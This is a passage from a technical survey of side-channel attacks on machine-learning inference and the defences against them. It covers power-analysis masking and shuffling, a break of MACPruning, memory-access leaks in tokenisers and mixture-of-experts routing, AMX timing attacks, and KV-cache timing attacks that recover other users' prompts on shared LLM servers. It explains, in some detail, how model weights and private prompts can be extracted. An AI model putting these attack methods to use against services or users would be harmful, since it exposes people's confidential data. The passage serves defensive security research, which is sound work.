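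Extra shares help only if the measurements are noisy. Multiplying measurements together also multiplies their noise, so each added share can greatly increase the number of traces an attacker needs. In the noise-free example above, a handful of traces would be enough. Most of the published designs, including MaskedNet and ModuloNET, use only d = 1.

### What masking costs

The detailed figures come from earlier work on small networks. MaskedNet runs on an FPGA and recognises handwritten digits using three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. Dubey and colleagues report that attacks on the unprotected version could succeed with only 200 traces. Masking made the network 2.8 times slower and 2.3 times larger in chip area.

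The follow-up, BoMaNet (2020), solved the sign problem by breaking the whole computation into single bits and applying Boolean masking to every gate. *ShuffleV* (Narkthong, Luo and Xu, 2025) puts the overhead of this group's masked designs at 3.5% in latency and 5.9 times in area. These figures don't match MaskedNet's and probably describe BoMaNet. If so, BoMaNet removed nearly all the delay by using far more circuitry.

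ModuloNET changes the network to suit the defence. Dubey and colleagues trained binarised networks to work with numbers that wrap around, so there is no separate sign to leak. This let them use low-overhead arithmetic masking for the weighted sums and keep Boolean masking for activations and comparisons. Accuracy fell by less than 0.5% on handwritten digits and less than 1% on small colour photographs. The digit-recognition design used between 34% and 43% fewer of the FPGA's two main kinds of circuit element than BoMaNet, at almost the same speed. It showed no first-order leak in tests on two kinds of trace, with a million of each. However, the researchers excluded attackers who practise on a chip of their own, as the BarraCUDA team did.

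Masking can also be done in software. In *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues (2022) built masked versions of the basic operations for small embedded devices. They proved that each masked operation is secure and showed that the operations remain secure in combination. They measured a slowdown of about 2 to 5 times.

Researchers have also built masking into custom chips. Maji and colleagues presented a neural-network chip at the 2022 International Solid-State Circuits Conference that uses threshold implementation to protect both the model's parameters and its inputs (cited in Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, *Double Strike*, 2026).

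A proof covers only the effects included in its model. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) cites work by Mehta and colleagues on heat-induced power leakage in masked neural networks, so testing at room temperature may not be enough.

### Shuffling

A weighted sum comes out the same in whatever order the chip adds the products, so shuffling can pick a new order for every run. The chip can perform n independent operations in n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders, which is 362,880 for the nine weights of a 3 × 3 image filter.

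That number overstates the protection, since the attacker never has to guess the order. At any fixed moment in the trace, the targeted multiplication occurs in one run out of n, which reduces the correlation of the correct guess to about 1/n of what it was. The number of traces needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so the attack takes about n² times as many traces as it would without shuffling, or 81 times as many for nine weights. If the attacker instead adds up the measurements from all n moments, the sum always includes the right multiplication, along with n times as much noise variance. The attack then takes only about n times as many traces as it would without shuffling, so shuffling is weak protection when n is small.

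The shuffled order must also stay secret. The usual way to generate it is the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which goes through a list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one. If the power trace reveals the swaps, the attacker can put the operations back in order. *Make Shuffling Great Again* proposes a version of the algorithm that resists this attack.

ShuffleV is a small processor that shuffles the instructions of any program without changes to the software. It is based on Ibex, an open-source processor for embedded devices. It keeps several instructions in a buffer and randomly picks the next one to run from those that are ready. An instruction isn't ready if it needs a result that the processor hasn't computed yet, which greatly reduces the choice. When ShuffleV ran a neural network with a four-instruction buffer and none of the optional improvements, it had only one ready instruction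 in 29% of cycles.

Narkthong and colleagues attacked a sum of five products, using an electromagnetic probe and up to a million traces. They also tested Ibex's built-in defence, which inserts dummy instructions at random.

| Processor | Added running time | Traces needed to recover a weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ibex, unprotected | none | 150 to 670 |
| Ibex with dummy instructions | 37.5% | 10,000 to 37,000 |
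| ShuffleV | 13.7% | 45,000 to 130,000 for the first four weights, leaving five equally good candidates; fifth weight not recovered |
| ShuffleV with dummy instructions | 41.8% | No weight recovered |

The first four weights were exposed because they came immediately after a signal that let the attackers see exactly when the computation began. There were few earlier instructions to mix them with. Narkthong and colleagues argue that a real attacker wouldn't have such a signal.

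ShuffleV took 9% to 13% longer than Ibex to run complete image-recognition networks, the largest of which was ResNet-50, with 26 million weights. Those figures are for shuffling without the dummy instructions used in the version that protected all five weights. The shuffling version of the test chip also used 23% more logic elements.

This adds little overhead compared with masking, but there is less evidence that it is secure. A million traces is not many for a determined attacker, since BarraCUDA recorded up to 20 million in ten days.

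Shuffling is also much better suited to processors that perform one operation at a time. Brosch and colleagues found that about 15 parallel multipliers could defeat an attack that measures the whole chip's power, and they see shuffling as an option for less parallel designs. A GPU could still process whole blocks of a matrix in random order, but each block would contain many multiplications in a fixed arrangement.

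### Protecting a chip that is already on sale

Most of these defences require a new chip or control over individual instructions, and owners of Google's Edge TPU have neither. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) put the randomness into the trained model instead. They train several versions of each layer, which do the same job with different weights, and choose one version of each layer at random for every run. With V versions of each of L layers, there are Vᴸ possible networks. They also pick versions at random during training so that every combination works, and use a training objective that rewards differences between versions.

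The Edge TPU can't execute an instruction such as "if the random number is 1, use version B", so the program multiplies the chosen version by 1 and the others by 0, then adds the results. This doesn't work for convolutional layers because the compiler requires their weights to be fixed. For those layers, the chip runs every version in a random order and keeps only one result.

Kurian and colleagues measured the leakage with a t-statistic, which shows how clearly the traces for one fixed input differ from those for random inputs. By convention, a value above 4.5 counts as a leak. They tested a small digit-recognition network with two versions of each of its two layers, using 100,000 traces. The peak t-statistic fell from 312 to 101 in the second layer, but only from 155 to 152 in the first. They attribute the first-layer result to the input, which the defence doesn't hide. The protected network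 took 3.4 times as long to run and needed 2.3 times as much storage. For EfficientNet, they protected only the first two layers, with three versions of each. The network then took 3.2 times as long to run, but its size grew by only 4%, and its accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points.

An average over different versions varies more, and this explains why the t-statistic falls. For two versions, the researchers derive

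t ≈ K / √(C‖ΔW‖² + C₀)

where ‖ΔW‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights and K, C and C₀ are constants for the device. Following this formula, they trained eight versions with a much stronger reward for being different. In the second layer, most of the trace fell below 4.5 and the peak was slightly above it, while the first layer still reached 42.

The defence makes leaks harder to detect but doesn't remove them. This run used only 20,000 traces, and the t-statistic of a real leak grows with the square root of the number of traces. With 100,000 traces, the same leaks would have t-statistics about 2.2 times as high, or roughly 94 in the first layer and 10 in the second.

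A low t-statistic is also only indirect evidence that the weights are safe. Kurian and colleagues evaluated the defence with the t-statistic but didn't try to extract the weights. An attacker needs only one version of each layer to get a working model. In the convolutional layers, the chip processes every version in every run, so only the shuffling of two or three items protects against CPA. By the rough estimate above, this would multiply the number of traces needed by at most 4 or 9.

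### Dual-rail logic, noise and misaligned traces

Dual-rail logic tries to remove the signal at its source. Each bit has two wires, and the circuit sets both to 0 before every step. It then raises one wire to represent a 0 or the other to represent a 1, so exactly one wire changes either way. The two wires must be almost identical in length and electrical load, or the difference leaks the bit. *ModuloNET*, by Dubey and colleagues, lists this need for precise control over the chip's layout as a drawback and notes that the effectiveness of such circuits is disputed. Designers must build the technique into a chip from the start.

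Noise generators and filters on the power supply, both listed by Mohammadi and colleagues, are simpler and require no change to the arithmetic. They make the attacker collect more traces, as does any noise that averaging can reduce.

Desynchronisation makes the same operation happen at a different time in each run, for example by adding random delays or varying the clock frequency. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) describes a method by Breier and colleagues that disguises the timing of activation functions on a microcontroller. The method added 2.8% to 11% overhead for a layer with 4,096 neurons.

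Attackers can often line the traces up again. The dummy instructions in Ibex made runs vary in length, but the lengths fell into a few clusters, so Narkthong and colleagues kept only the traces from one cluster. Casalino and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers recognised the random delays by their shape in the trace and cut them out.

### How an approximate defence failed

Neural networks tolerate small errors, which suggests a defence with less overhead. In MACPruning, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2025, the chip skips some calculations at random. The designers mark the pixels that matter most for accuracy. The chip always processes these but skips each of the others with a set probability, such as one half. The operations no longer line up from run to run, and the attacker doesn't know which products are in the running total. Ding and colleagues calculated that the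 number of traces an attacker needs would grow exponentially.

Casalino and colleagues broke the defence by reading the skips from the power trace. The original code wasn't public, so they wrote their own version from the published description and ran it on a microcontroller. The program checks whether each pixel is important and, if it isn't, whether to skip it. It runs different instructions in each case, so important pixels, unimportant pixels that are processed and skipped pixels each leave a pattern of a different length and shape. The attackers classified every segment of each trace by its pattern, kept the segments for important pixels and joined them into new traces that lined up perfectly. They also set the skipped pixels to zero in their copy of the input, so that their predictions matched what the chip had computed.

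Ordinary CPA on the protected network recovered 3 of the 25 important weights targeted. With the extra steps, it recovered 24 from the same 50,000 traces. The attack on the unprotected network had also failed to recover the remaining weight. In each case, the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew the earlier weights in the sum.

Casalino and colleagues argue that removing the telltale checks wouldn't help, because processing a pixel still looks different from skipping it. The chip never skips important pixels. If it skips the others half the time, the chance that it processes a given unimportant pixel in 20 runs in a row is about one in a million, so a small number of clean traces would show which pixels matter. They describe this second attack but didn't carry it out. Their title refers to approximation-based countermeasures in general, but they tested only MACPruning. The weakness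 comes from MACPruning's rule for choosing what to skip, so another approximate method might not share it.

### Large models on data-centre GPUs

None of these experiments protected a large language model or ran on a data-centre GPU. The largest network was ResNet-50, and a model with 70 billion weights is about 2,700 times larger.

Masking the weights of a 70-billion-weight model would probably add a very large overhead. Generating a token uses every weight, so fresh 32-bit masks would take 280 gigabytes of random numbers per token. Generating several users' answers at once would spread this overhead across them, and reusing masks would reduce it at some loss of security. Masking the inputs needs far less randomness, but the chip would still have to convert the model to whole numbers and handle softmax in every attention layer. A GPU's owner also can't add the registers that stop glitches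 inside its multipliers.

Kurian and colleagues say their training method should work on other hardware and other kinds of model, and it needs no new chip. But storing two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight would take 280 gigabytes instead of 140. Each pass through the training data also took 1.9 times as long for the digit network with two versions, and 2.7 times as long for EfficientNet with three versions of only two layers. For a developer whose largest expense is training, a similar increase in training time could cost more than guarding the machines.

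## Making running time and memory access independent of the data

Masking and shuffling hide a chip's numbers from someone with a probe, but a tenant or operator can use software on the same machine to observe how long the model's program takes and which parts of memory it uses. Constant-time code keeps running time, branches and memory addresses independent of secret data, so these observations don't reveal it. Data-obliviousness applies only to memory and requires the sequence of accesses to be the same for every secret input of a given size. Methods that randomise the sequence meet a slightly looser requirement, that an observer can't use the accesses to tell two such inputs apart.

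In most of a language model, running time and memory access already don't depend on the data. A dense layer multiplies its whole weight matrix by a list of numbers, in the same order whatever the numbers are. The exceptions are the steps that turn text into numbers and back, and shortcuts that save work on some inputs.

### Lookups at both ends

Many language models split text with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that ranks highest in a table. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "BPE" with a space before it. The program looks up space + B, B + P and P + E, joins the space to the B, and then looks up the new neighbouring pairs. An observer who knows which table entries the program read in the second round can tell which pair it joined in the first, and can replay the whole procedure. *OTRO*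 reports that an earlier attack, TDXRay, used this method against a virtual machine under Intel TDX, a TEE that encrypts the machine's memory, and recovered prompts that were over 90% similar to the originals.

The model then uses each token's number to fetch a row from the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. A row of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes up 8 KB, or two ordinary memory pages. An observer who learns only which page the program touched can therefore identify the token.

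At the output, the model produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A simple sampling program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and adds up the probabilities until the total exceeds that number. The loop stops sooner for a token near the start of the list, so its running time roughly indicates which token was chosen. The program then looks up the token's text in another table.

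A tenant can observe such lookups through the processor's cache, which keeps copies of recently used memory. In a Flush+Reload attack, the attacker removes a piece of shared memory from the cache, waits, and reads it again. A fast read means the victim has used that memory since it was removed. Prime+Probe doesn't need shared memory. The attacker fills part of the cache and later checks which of their own data the victim has displaced. *Detokenization Leaks* uses Flush+Reload on shared tokeniser code to time its Prime+Probe measurements precisely. The attack worked under default settings, including against OpenClaw, a popular agent program that people run on their own machines.

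The operator can see exactly which memory page a program tried to access, without the noise of a cache measurement. The host manages a protected virtual machine's memory, so it can block access to a page. When the virtual machine next touches that page, a page fault transfers control to the host.

### Skipped zeros and early exits

Neurons that ReLU sets to zero are inactive and contribute nothing to the next sum, so some serving programs don't read their weights. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in several ReLU-type models were active for an average of 1.5% to 26% of tokens, depending on the model. They ran one such serving program, PowerInfer, inside an Intel TDX virtual machine and used page faults to record which neurons' weights it read.

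Each neuron gives the attacker one bit per token. Fifteen ideal neurons could distinguish 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tokens, enough for a vocabulary of 32,000. In practice, 100 neurons in the first layer were enough to reconstruct prompts and answers almost perfectly. When several tokens fitted the same pattern, the attackers chose the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Recording the page faults slowed the victim by only 3.7% to 7.2%.

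The attackers needed a copy of the model's weights, which is realistic for an open model but not for a closely guarded one. A private LoRA adapter gave little protection, since the attack still worked with only the public base model's weights. Jo and colleagues suggest that an attacker could target a proprietary model by combining their method with other techniques, but they didn't test this.

The simplest remedy is to stop skipping zeros, but this loses a speed-up of up to two times. An operator could instead rearrange the weights at random and encrypt the model file, but the arrangement stays fixed between requests, so an attacker who can send prompts could learn it. Running the whole model on a GPU also defeats the attack, but some services split the work between the GPU and CPU to save GPU memory. In tests with only the less active half of the neurons on the CPU, the attack still recovered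 text perfectly from three of five models.

An early-exit model creates a similar leak because it stops after a few layers if its confidence score is already high, so its running time reveals how easy the input was. Running every layer for every input removes this leak but loses the time saved by stopping early. Reusing cached prompts also leaks information through running time.

### The choice of experts

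A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces some of its layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In the notation of *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026), slightly simplified, the router computes

p = softmax(Wh), S = TopK(p, k)

where h is the model's internal representation of the token, W the router's weights and S the k experts with the highest probabilities. Since h depends on the text, so does S.

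The choice of experts carries a lot of information about the text. The open model gpt-oss-20b picks 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to pick four, so the choices carry at most 15.1 bits per layer, or 363 bits per token. The router picks some combinations more often than others, and Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, lower this limit to about 206 bits. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a decoder on the expert choices for 100 million tokens, and it recovered 91.2% of the tokens in new 32-token passages. A simpler decoder that processed each token separately recovered 63.1%.

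They gave the decoder a perfect record of every choice of expert, so their result shows how much such a record reveals, not how easily someone can obtain it. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the choices through shared hardware. During prefill, the program groups the prompt's tokens by expert, so an attacker can see only how many tokens each expert receives. During decode, the model handles one token at a time, so an attacker can see which experts process each token.

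Researchers estimated the load on each expert in a mixture-of-experts model running on a CPU from how much of the cache it occupied, and identified individual experts by timing how long shared memory pages took to reload. On a GPU, they used performance counters and the small cache that stores address translations. They were 99.8% accurate at identifying which of 116 illnesses a medical prompt mentioned. They also reconstructed 92.8% of the tokens in answers on the CPU and 82.5% on the GPU.

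The 99.8% figure comes from short prompts that followed a known template. With free-form prompts of similar length, even an attacker with a perfect record of expert loads identified the illness only 56.5% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing. A model with only four experts per layer leaked much less, at 9.5%. The attacker must also share a CPU core with the victim or access the GPU's performance counters, and an operator can deny tenants both.

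An operator's logs can leak the same information without an attacker measuring anything. *When Routing Reveals Membership* lists even aggregated usage statistics among the signals that might reveal whether a text was in a private fine-tuning set. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting records of which experts were selected as carefully as the text itself.

### Branch-free selection and full scans

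Branch-free code computes both possible results and combines them using a mask m, a number whose bits are all 1s or all 0s:

r = (a AND m) OR (b AND NOT m)

This gives a if the bits of m are all 1s and b if they are all 0s, and the program runs the same instructions either way. ReLU is simpler because one of the two results is always zero. For −25, which is 11100111 in eight bits, the program copies the leading 1 into all eight positions and inverts them to get the mask 00000000. ANDing the mask with −25 gives 0. A positive number starts with a 0, so its mask is 11111111, which leaves the number unchanged.

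Sampling can use masks too. The program goes through the whole vocabulary every time and keeps the first token at which the running total of the probabilities exceeds a random number. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this takes 128,000 additions, far less work than the billions of multiplications that produced the probabilities.

A full-table scan applies the same method to a lookup, reading every row and keeping only the right one. For an embedding table with 128,000 rows of 4,096 two-byte numbers, each lookup reads

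128,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 1,048,576,000 bytes ≈ 1.05 GB

A model of that width with 8 billion parameters already reads about 16 GB of weights for each token it generates for a single user, so the scan adds only roughly 7% to the data read. A GPU can also look up all the tokens of a prompt in one pass over the table.

Scanning works much less well for the tokeniser. Lee and colleagues measured about 15.5 lookups per token for Llama 3.1, in tables with a total of 408,000 entries. At 16 bytes per entry, scanning all the tables for each lookup would read about 100 MB per token, or a terabyte for a prompt of 10,000 tokens. The lookups also depend on one another, so the program can't do them all in a single pass.

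### Oblivious RAM

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) reads only part of a table and keeps moving the entries so that their positions reveal nothing. Square-root ORAM stores N entries in a secret random order, together with √N dummies. For each lookup, the program first scans a small store of recently used entries, called the stash. If the entry isn't there, the program fetches it from the table and adds it to the stash. Otherwise, it fetches an unused dummy. An observer therefore sees the program access a new random position every time. After √N lookups, the dummies may run out, so the program reshuffles everything.

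The reshuffle must not reveal the new order, so it uses oblivious sorting, which makes the same comparisons whatever the data. To sort four numbers, a program can always compare positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. It swaps any pair that is in the wrong order and writes both numbers back whether or not it swapped them. Starting from 7, 2, 9, 4, the first two comparisons give 2, 7, 4, 9. The next two change nothing, and the last gives 2, 4, 7, 9. Bitonic sort, a common version, takes on the order of N log²N steps, compared with N log N for an ordinary sort.

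Tree ORAM avoids the mass reshuffle. It assigns each entry to a random path through a tree, reads the whole path on each lookup, and then assigns the entry to a new path. The program must also read the list of assignments secretly, so the list needs smaller ORAMs of its own.

| Method | Order of work per lookup | With 128,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Full scan | N | 128,000 |
| Square-root ORAM | √N for the stash, plus an average of √N × log²N for reshuffling | 360 plus 103,000 |
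| Tree ORAM | log²N | 290 |

These figures leave out constant factors, which can be large. When Lee and colleagues put Llama 3.1's tokeniser tables into a tree ORAM, the tokeniser became 19.3 times slower. Across the models they tested, this multiplied TTFT by 3.1 on average. Square-root ORAM made the tokeniser 114 times slower, or 3.6 times slower if they left out the reshuffling. Moving the unprotected tokeniser to the GPU, where the host can't see its memory accesses, made it 632 times slower.

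OTRO is designed to keep the fast lookups of square-root ORAM without waiting for the reshuffles. A tokeniser never writes to its tables, so the system can keep 26 to 40 separately shuffled copies and reshuffle the used ones in the background. It also enlarges the stash for Llama from 639 entries to 16,000, so each copy lasts 25 times as long before it needs reshuffling. It tokenises the prompt in chunks so the GPU can process one chunk while the CPU prepares the next.

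For three of the four models, OTRO roughly doubled TTFT on prompts of 2,000 words but shortened it by 2% to 4% on prompts of 100,000 words. The improvement comes from overlapping the CPU's work with the GPU's, which an unprotected service could also do. The fourth model, Gemma 3 4B, processed prompts faster than the reshuffling could keep up with, so its TTFT was still 1.4 to 1.9 times as long even for long prompts. The copies take up 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory. Protecting the conversion of tokens back into text added less than 1% to the time per token.

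ORAM hides which entries a program reads but not how many. In a test with 20,000 known prompts, an observer who knew a prompt's length could narrow it down to the equivalent of about 46 equally likely candidates. Counting the lookups as well reduced this to three. OTRO adds dummy lookups to round up the count, which brings the number of candidates back to 46 but leaves the length visible.

### Giving every expert the same work

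A design for one task can be much faster than a general-purpose ORAM. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) protects the training of networks with hundreds of thousands of output neurons, only a few of which are active for each example. It goes through the neurons in a fixed order and obliviously fetches the examples that each one needs. It was 13 to 470 times faster than a version built on a tree ORAM, and reduced one run from 208 hours to about 26 minutes. Both systems are protected, so these figures don't show how much slower TENNOR is than unprotected training.

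MoE models could use a similar method, called fixed expert capacity. The program sorts tokens obliviously into groups of equal size, one for each expert, and fills the empty places with dummies. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, one of the models in *MoEcho*, has 64 experts per layer and uses six for each token. In a batch of 1,024 tokens, each expert receives 96 on average. Giving every expert 144 places would increase the experts' arithmetic by half.

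If more than 144 tokens choose the same expert, the surplus tokens skip it. This can make the answers worse, and it also creates a leak when several users share a batch, because one user's tokens can crowd out another's. Jo and colleagues cite attacks that exploit such shared routing to drop or steal other users' tokens. Only a capacity of 1,024 ensures that no tokens are crowded out, and it multiplies the experts' arithmetic by almost 11. When the model generates an answer for a single user, it processes only one token at a time, so keeping the work equal requires running every expert.

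Running every expert for every token would take up to 1,050 ÷ 49 ≈ 21 times the arithmetic for a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. The multiple is lower for long conversations because running more experts doesn't add to the work of attending to earlier text. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running all 16 experts instead of 2 could take up to eight times as long, and considers it impractical for busy services.

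Nuriyev and Kulp list less drastic measures, including adding dummy work, randomly varying the routing and periodically renumbering the experts, but did not measure their overhead. For an operator worried only about other tenants, moving those tenants to another machine is likely to be much cheaper than doing 21 times as much arithmetic.

### When the compiler or the hardware brings the leak back

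A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and it may change anything, including the running time, as long as the result stays the same. It can recognise the masked selection above as a choice between a and b, and replace it with a faster branch. Qu and colleagues use branch-free building blocks but explicitly don't claim that the compiled program is oblivious. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that one comparison in OTRO still contains a data-dependent branch, which an attacker could detect by monitoring how the processor predicts branches. Developers need to check the compiled program, and check it again whenever the compiler changes. Specialised tools exist for this.

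Even when a program runs the same instructions, its running time can depend on the data. Recent Intel server processors include Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a unit that multiplies small matrices. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) timed a program that performed 1,000 AMX multiplications. It took 54,005 cycles on average when the matrices contained no zeros and 38,747 when they contained only zeros. The researchers suspect that the hardware does less work on zeros.

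They used this to find which of the 64 weights in a single-layer network were zero. Changing an input from zero to another number slows the multiplication only if the corresponding weight isn't zero. They sent many random inputs, timed the responses, and classified all 64 weights correctly in 50 minutes. At that rate, classifying the weights of a 70-billion-weight model would take about 100,000 years, and the attacker would still not know the values of the nonzero weights.

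AMX also saves power by switching off in stages when idle. GATEBLEED exploits the time AMX takes to switch back on, which ranges from about 50 cycles soon after the last multiplication to 20,000 after a long pause. An attacker on the same core can time one multiplication of their own to learn how recently the model used AMX. Adding idle instructions to the shorter path through a model makes the total running time constant but doesn't stop the attack, because AMX still switches off in stages while those instructions run.

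Kalyanapu and colleagues used the signal for membership inference, which means determining whether a text was in a model's training data. They built a Transformer with a deep expert and a shallow one, and its training texts went disproportionately to the shallow one. The wake-up time showed which expert had run, which let them classify texts with 81% accuracy. The attack correctly identified 78% of the training texts and 84% of the others.

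The experiment strongly favoured the attacker. Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues explain in a follow-up article, also called *GATEBLEED*, that they deliberately gave the experts different depths. They trained on 784 sentences and tested on 300 others, and they describe the accuracy as an upper bound under their routing and noise conditions. They could always identify the expert when the depths differed by at least eight layers, but accuracy fell to 69% for a difference of three layers and to 46%, no better than guessing, for a difference of two. Models whose experts are all the same size should therefore leak much less this way.

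The original paper measured several fixes:

| Fix | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AMX fully on | up to 12% | none |
| Hold it at the first power-saving stage | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Hold it at the second stage | 5% | 11.1% |
| Hold it at the coldest stage | none | 35% |
| Reset it whenever the core switches programs | under 2% to 11.6% | under 2% to 30% |

The overhead of resetting depends on how often the core switches programs, which ranges from fewer than 10 to 1,000 times a second. Kalyanapu and colleagues consider resetting the most practical option. However, a reset leaves AMX cold, and Dizani and colleagues found that zeros affect its timing significantly only when it is cold. They recommend keeping AMX warm, which uses 2.59% to 12.33% more power and should stop both attacks.

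Intel confirmed both findings. In June 2024, the server maker Lenovo released firmware version 3.20, which blocks the most serious variants of GATEBLEED. Dizani and colleagues tested a server with firmware of the same version number and date, and its timing still depended on the zeros.

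## Leaks from shared serving systems and encrypted traffic

Customers can learn about other people's conversations by timing the model's answers to their own prompts, and eavesdroppers can do so by recording encrypted packets. Neither needs access to the machine that runs the model.

### How prefix caching reveals prompts

The KV cache entries for a token depend on every token before it, so two prompts can share stored entries only for the tokens before the point where they first differ. This kind of reuse is called prefix caching. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one user asking an imagined IT expert how to install Windows and another asking the same expert how to install Linux. The service can reuse the entries for everything except the last word.

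The serving program vLLM stores the results in blocks, by default of 16 tokens. It labels each block with a hash, a short code computed from the data:

h₀ = H(tokens of block 0), hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens of block j)

Each block's label depends on the previous block's label, so changing a token changes the labels of its block and every later block. SGLang, another serving program, keeps the results in a tree and can match one token at a time.

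*Governing the KV Cache* tested a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU. Time to first token fell from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds when a prompt shared its first 2,119 tokens with an earlier one, and from 104.1 to 38.7 milliseconds when it shared 1,447. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that this gap grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model. The gap is smaller on faster GPUs and disappears on busy servers, where queueing delays far outweigh the time saved, so large models on quiet servers are the easiest targets.

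*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attack called EarlyBird. The attacker guesses the next token of someone else's prompt, sends the guess and checks whether the answer starts sooner. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of 89% for the attack, with about 113 requests per token.

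Wu and colleagues' PROMPTPEEK attack uses the order of answers instead of TTFT. SGLang can serve waiting requests in order of how much cached text they match, so if an attacker sends many guesses together, the correct one moves up the queue. On a 13-billion-parameter model, the attack recovered all or part of the user's input 99% of the time when the attacker knew the surrounding template, and it succeeded 95% of the time with no background knowledge. An attacker with the template needed only 60 requests to learn a user's gender, age, weight and height.

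Matching in blocks of 16 tokens makes this kind of guessing much harder, because with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens a block has about 10⁸³ possible contents. But *Governing the KV Cache* points out that many business prompts are filled-in forms, such as a request to show the transactions for a given account. If only an eight-digit account number is unknown, there are 10⁸ possibilities. An attacker checking whether one particular account appears in the cache needs only one request, whatever the block size. Several defences don't stop this because they let an attacker's first guess through.

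### A separate cache for each user

The simplest defence is to include the user's identity in the label. KVGov, the system proposed in *Governing the KV Cache*, computes a code called a salt from a secret key and the user's identity, and adds it to the first block. Later blocks inherit the difference, so two users who send the same text get different labels. Computing the salt adds 1.3 microseconds per request.

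vLLM added a similar option after the disclosure of a vulnerability, CVE-2025-46570, but leaves it off by default. An operator who can't change the serving program can put a user identifier at the start of every prompt, which has the same effect. Neither method protects a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer to any sufficiently similar question. That needs a separate search index for each user.

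The 0% attack success rate reported for KVGov comes from a simulation in which one user's guess can't match another user's text by construction. The simulation confirms the logic but doesn't test a working implementation. It also treats PROMPTPEEK as an attack on time to first token (TTFT), although PROMPTPEEK uses the order in which answers arrive. Separate caches should remove that clue too.

With separate caches, the GPU must recompute text that several users' prompts have in common, so the slowdown depends on how much the prompts overlap. In three datasets, Chu and colleagues found that between 9% and 63% of cached text could be reused across users. Separating the caches increased time to first token (TTFT) by 2.3% to 8.9% for Llama 2 13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% for the 70B model. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) measured an increase of 44% to 46% for a 14-billion-parameter model answering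 public prompts.

Commercial providers usually separate caches by groups of users rather than by individual user. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI keeps one cache per organisation, Anthropic one per workspace and Google's Vertex AI one per project. People who share a cache can still test what a colleague has sent. Outside researchers have also audited providers' caches by timing their public services.

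### Sharing only some of the text

SafeKV, by Chu and colleagues, tries to share harmless text and keep the rest private. Every new block starts as private and becomes shareable only after passing checks that run in the background. SafeKV first uses rules to find obvious identifiers such as email addresses, then a small language model to check less obvious cases, and finally a large model for those that remain uncertain. It makes a block private again if other users' requests look like probing. Chu and colleagues report up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches.

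SafeKV's protection depends on recognising secrets. Pennas and colleagues built their own version of SafeKV, whose code isn't public, and found that it missed secrets in about 3% of prompts. It missed an email address with its punctuation spelled out as words and the remark "I pick up insulin weekly", which reveals a likely diagnosis without naming one.

CacheSolidarity records which user created each cache entry and ignores the meaning of the text. Suppose a victim's prompt consists of a common template followed by a name. An attacker who sends the template with the wrong name reuses the entries for the template, and the system flags the last entry the two users share. On the attacker's next guess, the system stops reusing entries at the flagged one and recomputes the rest, so the response is equally slow whether or not the name is correct.

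Pennas and colleagues prove that an attacker's pattern of cache hits and misses doesn't depend on other users' data, except in two cases. The defense doesn't protect a secret in the first block, because there is no earlier entry to flag, and it doesn't stop an attacker whose first guess is correct. In four datasets, at most 1.35% of the prompts had a secret in the first block, and a simulated attacker's first guess was correct for 1.5% to 5%.

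Those percentages depend on the attacker. The simulation used BERT, an older and fairly small language model, to guess the missing words. An attacker checking whether a particular patient or account number appears already knows what to guess and needs only one guess. Pennas and colleagues accept that full separation is the only reliable choice where users need absolute security.

CacheSolidarity's checks add only 0.007 milliseconds per request. Its time to first token was on average within 5% to 10% of the time with unrestricted cache sharing, and up to 30% lower than with separate caches. It was faster than SafeKV in most tests, but those tests ran SafeKV's small model on the same GPU as the main model, where each check took about two seconds. When SafeKV had a separate GPU, its speed was close to CacheSolidarity's.

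KVGov proposes to allow sharing by adding the salt where users' prompts start to differ instead of in the first block. With 2,000 shared tokens followed by 119 private ones, this would keep an estimated 93% of the time that caching saves, as calculated from the TTFT measurements. vLLM doesn't yet support the method. Someone must also decide where the private text begins, which is the same problem that SafeKV's classifier has. Sharing the opening can also be risky, since it may contain a company's confidential instructions to the model.

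*CachePrune* (2026) describes another selective design, which reuses smaller segments of text. It reports 4.5 times lower time to first token than earlier approaches and says the design eliminates direct leakage through cache reuse.

### Mirage, and what its proof assumes

Mirage keeps one shared cache but delays some answers. For every sensitive opening, it counts how many different continuations a user has tried. By default, it answers the first at normal speed, but a second soon afterwards triggers a lockdown. Mirage then holds back every answer for that opening until about the time by which 97% of answers to genuine cache misses would have started, plus a margin.

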